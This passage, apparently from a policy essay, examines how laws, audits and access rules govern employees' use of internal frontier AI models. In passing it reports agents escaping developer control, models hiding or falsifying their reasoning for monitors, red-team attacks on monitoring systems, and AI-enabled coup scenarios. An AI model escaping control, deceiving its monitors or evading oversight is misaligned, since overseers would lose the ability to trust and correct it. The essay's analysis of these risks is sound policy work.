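| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

In both states, a developer must publish a report on a new model when it offers the model to a third party, but not when it keeps the model inside the company. A large developer must still describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model evades oversight. It must also review its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

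The developer must then follow its framework, but Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that neither law sets a minimum standard for what the framework contains. A company can therefore comply while committing to few limits on staff access. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

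The state laws also cover only very large harms. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The definition clearly covers an employee who uses a model to design a biological weapon, but it may not cover one who directs a model step by step through a cyberattack, because a human is overseeing the attack.

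The reporting rule for stolen model weights has a similar gap. Developers must report a theft that results in death or injury, so if an employee secretly sells a copy, the developer may not have to report it until someone is killed or injured as a result.

New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will depend on officials to read them closely. The state is still hiring those officials. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported that the state's AI office made its first full-time hire in September. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already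 use.

The EU's Code comes closer to regulating staff access. The Code requires signatories to protect against insiders who steal or sabotage a model, and against models that do the same. Its security appendix also calls for background checks on people who could reach unencrypted weights, and for limiting access to the people and software that need it. Like RAND's caps, these measures mainly concern the weights, not who may send requests to a model.

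### How an internal model can escape the rules

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three recurring gaps.

Neither state law defines "extensively", so the scope of the rules is unclear. The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could argue that the use of a writing assistant by 10,000 employees is extensive but the use of a powerful hacking model by 30 engineers is not.

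Assessments also happen at set times, while internal models can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to more tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company need not report this ahead of schedule if it classes each change as minor under its own criteria. The next quarterly summary should mention the resulting model but need not include test data. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when the company has reason to believe that changes have materially undermined its earlier safety argument, which again leaves the judgement to the company.

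Officials have no independent way to learn which internal models exist. Customers, researchers and journalists find problems in public models but never see internal ones. New York's register will list developers but not the models they run. The federal proposal would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would have no effect while the model stayed inside the company.

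Delaney and colleagues propose a partial fix for the timing problem. A company with an internal system riskier than anything it has released would report every three months, and within 14 days if a change or an incident undermined the system's safety case. Adding one new tool would not by itself require an early report. That exception seems too generous for a company with many products, because a single tool can connect a model to live code or customers' data, and the regulator might not learn of it for three months.

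### The EU's research exemption

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment. The main argument that it does is that the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system "for own use". On that reading, the Act would cover a company that gives an internal assistant to its staff in Paris. Pistillo also identifies other routes to coverage, including one for companies outside the EU whose systems produce output used in the EU. An American company might therefore be covered if its California staff ran the model and sent the results to colleagues in Dublin.

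These arguments work for AI systems, but the duties on the most dangerous general-purpose models apply once a company places the model itself on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, since a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. The recital excludes some models used for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but are not binding, so a company could still contest this reading.

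The strongest objection to coverage rests on two exemptions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system is on the market or in service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer could argue that a model that automates its AI research fits this description exactly.

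Kwon and Casper reply that Article 2(6) is for systems such as deliberately flawed models built for safety experiments, and that speeding up commercial development is not scientific research in the Act's sense. Pistillo considers the exemption especially complex but argues that its most plausible meaning is compatible with covering internal deployment. The word "sole" also supports coverage, particularly at a multi-product company, because a model used both to design experiments and to rewrite advertising software doesn't have research as its only purpose. A laboratory that kept a model for research alone would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

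### Foreign employees and export rules

In June 2026 the US government issued a directive blocking foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, days after unveiling them, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained offline at that point, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two.

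Taken literally, a ban on use by foreign nationals would cover Anthropic engineers on work visas as well as foreign customers. O'Brien does not mention Anthropic's staff, so his account doesn't establish whether the directive applied inside the company or whether any employee lost access. The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos saw no factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that weren't also present in other public models. An executive order from the same month created a separate, voluntary scheme in which the government can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The scheme does not restrict earlier use by staff.

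When an employee in the United States shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign colleague, US export rules treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation can count as sharing. The company needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that country would require one, and the rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents or have refugee status.

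This rule fits controlled source code or technical knowledge better than ordinary inference access. A colleague who only sends requests to a model receives its answers, not the technology behind it, although an answer could contain controlled code or technical knowledge. The June directive, as O'Brien describes it, avoided this distinction by restricting use.

A company's access system could also check nationality at each request, but nationality is a poor substitute for need-to-know. It would exclude a foreign security engineer who needs the model for work and admit a citizen in marketing who has no need for it.

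### Reporting how many employees have access

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how senior they are and what access tiers exist. This would help outsiders judge the risk from insiders and how much power a few people hold. Developers would also disclose which uses they prohibit, such as unsupervised access to customer data, and whether auditors review their internal practices. They would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

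Charnock and colleagues give priority to four disclosures: the worrying behaviours a company monitors, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. They chose these because they bring large benefits with little burden or risk. Staff access is not on the list, but a count of users by access tier seems to meet the same standard, since a company with a working access system should be able to produce it in minutes. Without the count, a regulator can't tell whether 50 people or 5,000 can use a helpful-only model.

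The usual objection is that such details help competitors and attackers. A sudden rise in the number of users might reveal a new project, and a spy could use a list of those users to choose whom to bribe. Charnock and colleagues would treat these details like other sensitive ones, publishing a summary and keeping a fuller report private. Delaney and colleagues, who are more cautious about insiders, would put access counts, vetting procedures and records of security violations in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use them as a guide.

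The risk of publishing information about internal access depends on how detailed it is. A statement that "about 400 employees can use the model and 20 can copy its weights" would help an attacker little, but names, approval rules and the settings that trigger alarms would help a lot. So it seems reasonable to publish rounded counts and give the rest only to regulators. Competitors might still learn something from the counts, but publishing them a few months late would make them much less useful.

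Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company obliged to publish its weaknesses may search for them less thoroughly, or excuse poor controls by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. Outsiders also cannot easily verify what a company reports. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because their published frameworks remain on record. But that record deters a company only if somebody can eventually discover the truth, which is difficult when the model is used only inside the company.

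### Internal audit

Internal auditors, who are employees that check other departments' work, are most useful when they report to the board of directors rather than to the managers they examine. To audit access to a model, they could compare the list of accounts with the approvals and with each person's current project, then test whether the system refuses an expired account. They need the access records but not the model, so the audit doesn't require giving anyone else access to it.

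Auditors can check a random sample of accounts rather than all of them. If 5% of accounts belong to people with no current need for access, a sample of 60 will miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If the figure is 1%, auditors need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. They should, however, check everyone who can copy the weights or use a helpful-only model, because those groups ought to be small and one mistake could be serious.

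The dispute over GPT-4's safety approvals illustrates why auditors should report directly to the board. By Keach Hagey's account, Helen Toner learned the facts about the approvals only by asking management for proof. With an audit report, every director would have had that information.

Both state laws require large developers to review their frameworks each year, but developers do this review themselves, and the laws do not specifically require them to check access lists. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published an internal audit of who can use their models.

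Internal auditors also share their employer's habits and blind spots, and outsiders sometimes find problems that staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

After the break-in at Hugging Face became public, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on their statements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

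| Assessor | Scope | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and plans a later test of the monitoring system |
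| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

OpenAI keeps considerable control over Transluce's embedded assessment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce may examine at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, but cannot publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings, including any withheld from the public.

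The assessors won some protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

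These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for outside assessments that OpenAI published in September still gave the company time to fix problems before findings were published. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that too many employees have access, because the company could correct that quietly before anyone learned of it.

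Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, which could discourage an employee who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

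The critics are right that OpenAI did not keep the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody forced it to act. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may produce useful safety research, but it is a weaker outside check than a report written for the public.

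None of the four has announced a review of which employees can use OpenAI's models, or why. Apollo will examine internal use, but for misconduct by the models rather than by the people using them. An assessor already working on site could do this review at little extra cost by checking a sample of accounts against current projects and publishing only the share that failed.

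## What restricting access costs

Restricting access to a model excludes some employees who would have found or fixed its flaws, or questioned decisions about it. A restriction meant to make the model safer can therefore also leave its dangers unnoticed, or leave too much power with the people who still have access.

### Warnings that stay apart

The 9/11 Commission made the best-known case against need-to-know. According to its 2004 report, the CIA knew in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and learned two months later that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on its watchlist until August 2001. The next month, both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

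During the search for the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar shortly before the September 11 attacks, an FBI analyst excluded an experienced criminal investigator because she believed the rules barred him. The 9/11 Commission concluded that he could have taken part. Staff may apply a restriction more broadly than its text requires because they are more likely to be punished for sharing too much than for sharing too little.

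The Commission's general objection was that need-to-know assumes someone can know in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted agencies to write reports in their most shareable form, keep sensitive sources separate, and control access to particular data rather than to whole networks.

Wider sharing also made a large leak possible. After 2001 the State Department made many diplomatic cables available on a classified network that the military used. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave about 250,000 of them to WikiLeaks, and the department then cut off the network's access to its cables.

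OpenAI also had early warnings that nobody connected. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relays a United Nations panel's finding about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. California is suing OpenAI over the attack, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and that, by its own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Neither document blames an access rule, so the case does not show that secrecy caused OpenAI to miss the warnings.

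More openness would not have fixed every failure before the break-in. Citing The New York Times, 20 House Democrats wrote in a letter that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to meet the release dates. If so, the people with authority already had the information and did not act on it.

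A company can let more people read about a model than use it. Suppose each person who can read a project's test results and incident reports has a 2% chance of recognising and reporting a particular problem. The chance that at least one person reports it is 33% with 20 readers and 98% with 200. The 98% is optimistic, because readers may each assume that a colleague has already spoken up. Expanding the group from 20 to 200 also raises the chance that it contains a bad actor from 2% to 18%, at the illustrative 0.1% yearly risk used earlier. But if only 20 of the 200 can send the model requests, most of the dishonest readers could do nothing worse than leak a report.

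### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

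OpenAI said it had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or give specific reasons.

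The three gave their own accounts on 8 October, in a joint letter and separate posts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it.
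- Balesni said he believed OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the news site The Information. Constantin reports that they deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

The dispute may involve more than METR. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another outside safety group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such details, which could help an attacker. But disappearing messages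 leave little evidence for either side, and OpenAI has published none, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

Wang's account describes a familiar failure, and if it is accurate, an automatic end date on her mailbox access would have removed both the temptation and the dispute. Korbak's case is harder because his job required him to share information. A contact like him needs written terms on what he may share and someone who can quickly answer requests that fall outside them.

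The researchers say current employees are now afraid to speak. No survey of OpenAI's staff confirms this, but the fear is understandable because the company refused to give specific reasons for the firings, so employees can't tell which conduct to avoid. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving auditors less access. Outsiders already had little access. METR and Redwood had six days inside OpenAI after the break-in, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in September that new reporting suggested the company might have limited the audit.

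### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection depends on who receives the report. The table is based on the statute's text, as FindLaw reproduces it.

| Who receives the report | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
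| Someone with authority over the employee | Yes |
| A covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Yes |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | Not on the list |
| A journalist | Not on the list |

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He spoke before the researchers published their letter, and did not judge whether OpenAI was right to fire them. Even if OpenAI fired Korbak over his conversations with METR, SB 53 would not protect those conversations.

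The law could still help the three if they had reported a qualifying danger to a manager. They would have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The public accounts don't establish whether any of them made such a report.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other gaps. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken, and it is unclear how many people that covers. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection. The state's labour commissioner can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.

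Whistleblowers at AI companies had less protection before SB 53. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help him because it covered violations of the law, and the risks that worried him weren't illegal. Proposals for federal protection were still before Congress in August 2026.

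Under SB 53, no company policy or contract, including a need-to-know rule, may stop a covered employee from taking a qualifying report to the attorney general, but employees can report only what they know. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. In a compartment of 20 people, the details of an anonymous complaint may identify its author. The law requires that a complaint be withheld from any officer or director accused in it, and a company could extend the same rule to the leaders of a restricted project.

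### Power for the people on the list

A shorter access list gives a greater advantage to whoever remains on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of many soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The leader of an organisation might replace staff with systems personally loyal to him or her, or somebody might secretly train loyalties into systems that others rely on. A small group might also have sole access to the strongest AI abilities in planning, weapons design and hacking.

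Access rules most directly affect the danger that only a few people will be able to use a powerful model. A few executives with sole access to a model that is exceptionally good at hacking could read their colleagues' messages, learn who opposed them and act before anyone noticed. They would also have an advantage over governments and competitors that had only older models. Stix and colleagues describe a related scenario, in which a company automates its AI research and keeps each improvement to itself. The company gains power without public scrutiny, and outsiders may not notice until the gap is too large to close.

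Opening the model to all staff would be a poor remedy, because employees work for the same leaders, outsiders would still have no access, and the risk of theft would grow. The scenarios also depend on AI replacing most of the people whose cooperation a seizure of power requires, and nobody has documented such a case. The available evidence concerns lesser alleged abuses, such as the disputed account of GPT-4's safety approvals that Altman gave OpenAI's directors.

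A better answer is to divide authority. Davidson and colleagues want developers to apply safeguards to their own senior staff and to share powerful capabilities among several independent parties. If a chief executive wanted a helpful-only model for a confidential project, the access system would require approval from several people, including someone whose pay and promotion the executive does not control. Otherwise, all the approvers might simply do what the executive wants.

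The logs should go to storage that a board committee or outside body controls. Neither the executive nor any administrator who reports to the executive should be able to edit them, and the model should stop answering if the logs stop arriving. The committee also needs staff to read the logs.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would apply a similar principle to every consequential decision about a model. Before anyone acts, a record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who made the decision, and whether the company could still reverse it. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The names of challengers would stay with the supervisor, so a junior employee could object without penalty. They also want an independent observer to watch the company test its power to stop a model.

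Recording objections would make it harder for a leader to bypass one and later deny having heard it. The main weakness, which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, is that a record has little value if it can't lead to a correction or a penalty. A board loyal to the leader could read every log and still do nothing, which is a reason to send some records to a regulator as well.

### Slower research and defence

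Controls on dangerous germs are one of the few cases in which researchers have measured how much restrictions hinder research. In a 2010 study in the journal *PNAS*, Dias and colleagues examined papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the United States tightened its rules in 2001 and 2002. The number of papers and researchers grew, and work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US funding, and authors left the field faster than in a comparison field. Funding had surged after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and some of it probably paid for new laboratories, so the rules may not explain the whole increase in cost per paper.

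Most evidence of harm from restricting access to AI models comes from single cases. Cyber defenders could not use Anthropic's Mythos 5 for part of June 2026, because the company took it offline in response to a US directive against its use by foreign nationals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of a recent model to allow more time for security. No large developer appears to have published a case in which an internal access rule delayed a particular safety project, or a count of researchers whose applications it refused. This is only weak evidence that the rules do little harm, because refused researchers may be bound by confidentiality.

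The kind of access testers get can matter as much as how long they have it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers who can only send requests to a model miss problems they could find by examining its internal workings or training it further. A cautious company most wants to limit those kinds of access.

Restrictions can also favour safety work. Anthropic's 24-hour block on Mythos Preview gave its safety specialists the model before everyone else. OpenAI gives outside assessors the resources each evaluation needs, and Mowshowitz quotes a list that includes saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This need-to-know approach helps researchers, but the company decides what an evaluation needs, and researchers looking for an unknown fault can't always say in advance where it will be. A standing allowance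 for exploratory work, with full logging and a quick appeal against refusals, would partly solve this problem.

### Workarounds

Employees who can't do their jobs within the rules often find a way around them. Koppel and colleagues documented this among hospital staff in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015). Staff wrote passwords on sticky notes and put foam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they stepped away. Some teams had their most junior member keep pressing the space bar to stop the computer from locking.

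In a 2017 study of shared passwords, Hassidim and colleagues surveyed 299 medical staff and found that about 74%, including every resident doctor in the sample, had used a colleague's login to reach patients' records. Students and interns often lacked an account or the permissions their duties required. The respondents were not a random sample, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere, but workers in many offices would recognize the reasons.

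An engineer waiting three days for approval might borrow a colleague's session, paste the answers into an ordinary document, or turn to an open-weight model that the company doesn't monitor. A shared login is particularly damaging for a restricted model because the service gives the borrower the owner's permissions and logs the borrower's activity under the owner's name.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) found that employees in a large organisation often cared about security, and invented their own precautions when the official ones got in the way of their work. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) suggests that people will put only a limited amount of effort into security for their employer's sake, and that compliance falls once the rules demand more.

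If access checks take ten minutes a day from each of 5,000 employees, the company loses about 833 hours daily, the work of roughly 104 people. If only 50 employees need the checks, it loses about eight hours, or one person's working day. This difference is a strong argument for concentrating the most burdensome rules on a few models.

None of these studies concerned frontier models, and a company shouldn't abandon a control over model weights because engineers dislike it. It can make the control technically hard to bypass and keep the approved route fast. Urgent work may need emergency access that alerts a reviewer at once and ends within hours, as some hospitals allow for patients' records. The company should measure how long approvals take, because a growing queue is an early sign that people will stop using the approved route.

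### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies permanently. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

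One proposal was to keep the models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This would prevent members of the public from directing the strongest models at will. It would also let the companies decide which outsiders benefit and on what terms, which is the concentration of power that Davidson and colleagues fear.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. In their replies, neither company committed to releasing its strongest models or to keeping them internal.

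The sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how dangerous the models are. But the events of 2026 support Anthropic's point. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes public safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

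Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, withholding the models from customers doesn't solve the most serious problem, because the models would still be working on the company's own code and research. A company that withholds a model it can't control would need to restrict access by its own staff and automated programs just as strictly, or stop running the model until it can control it.
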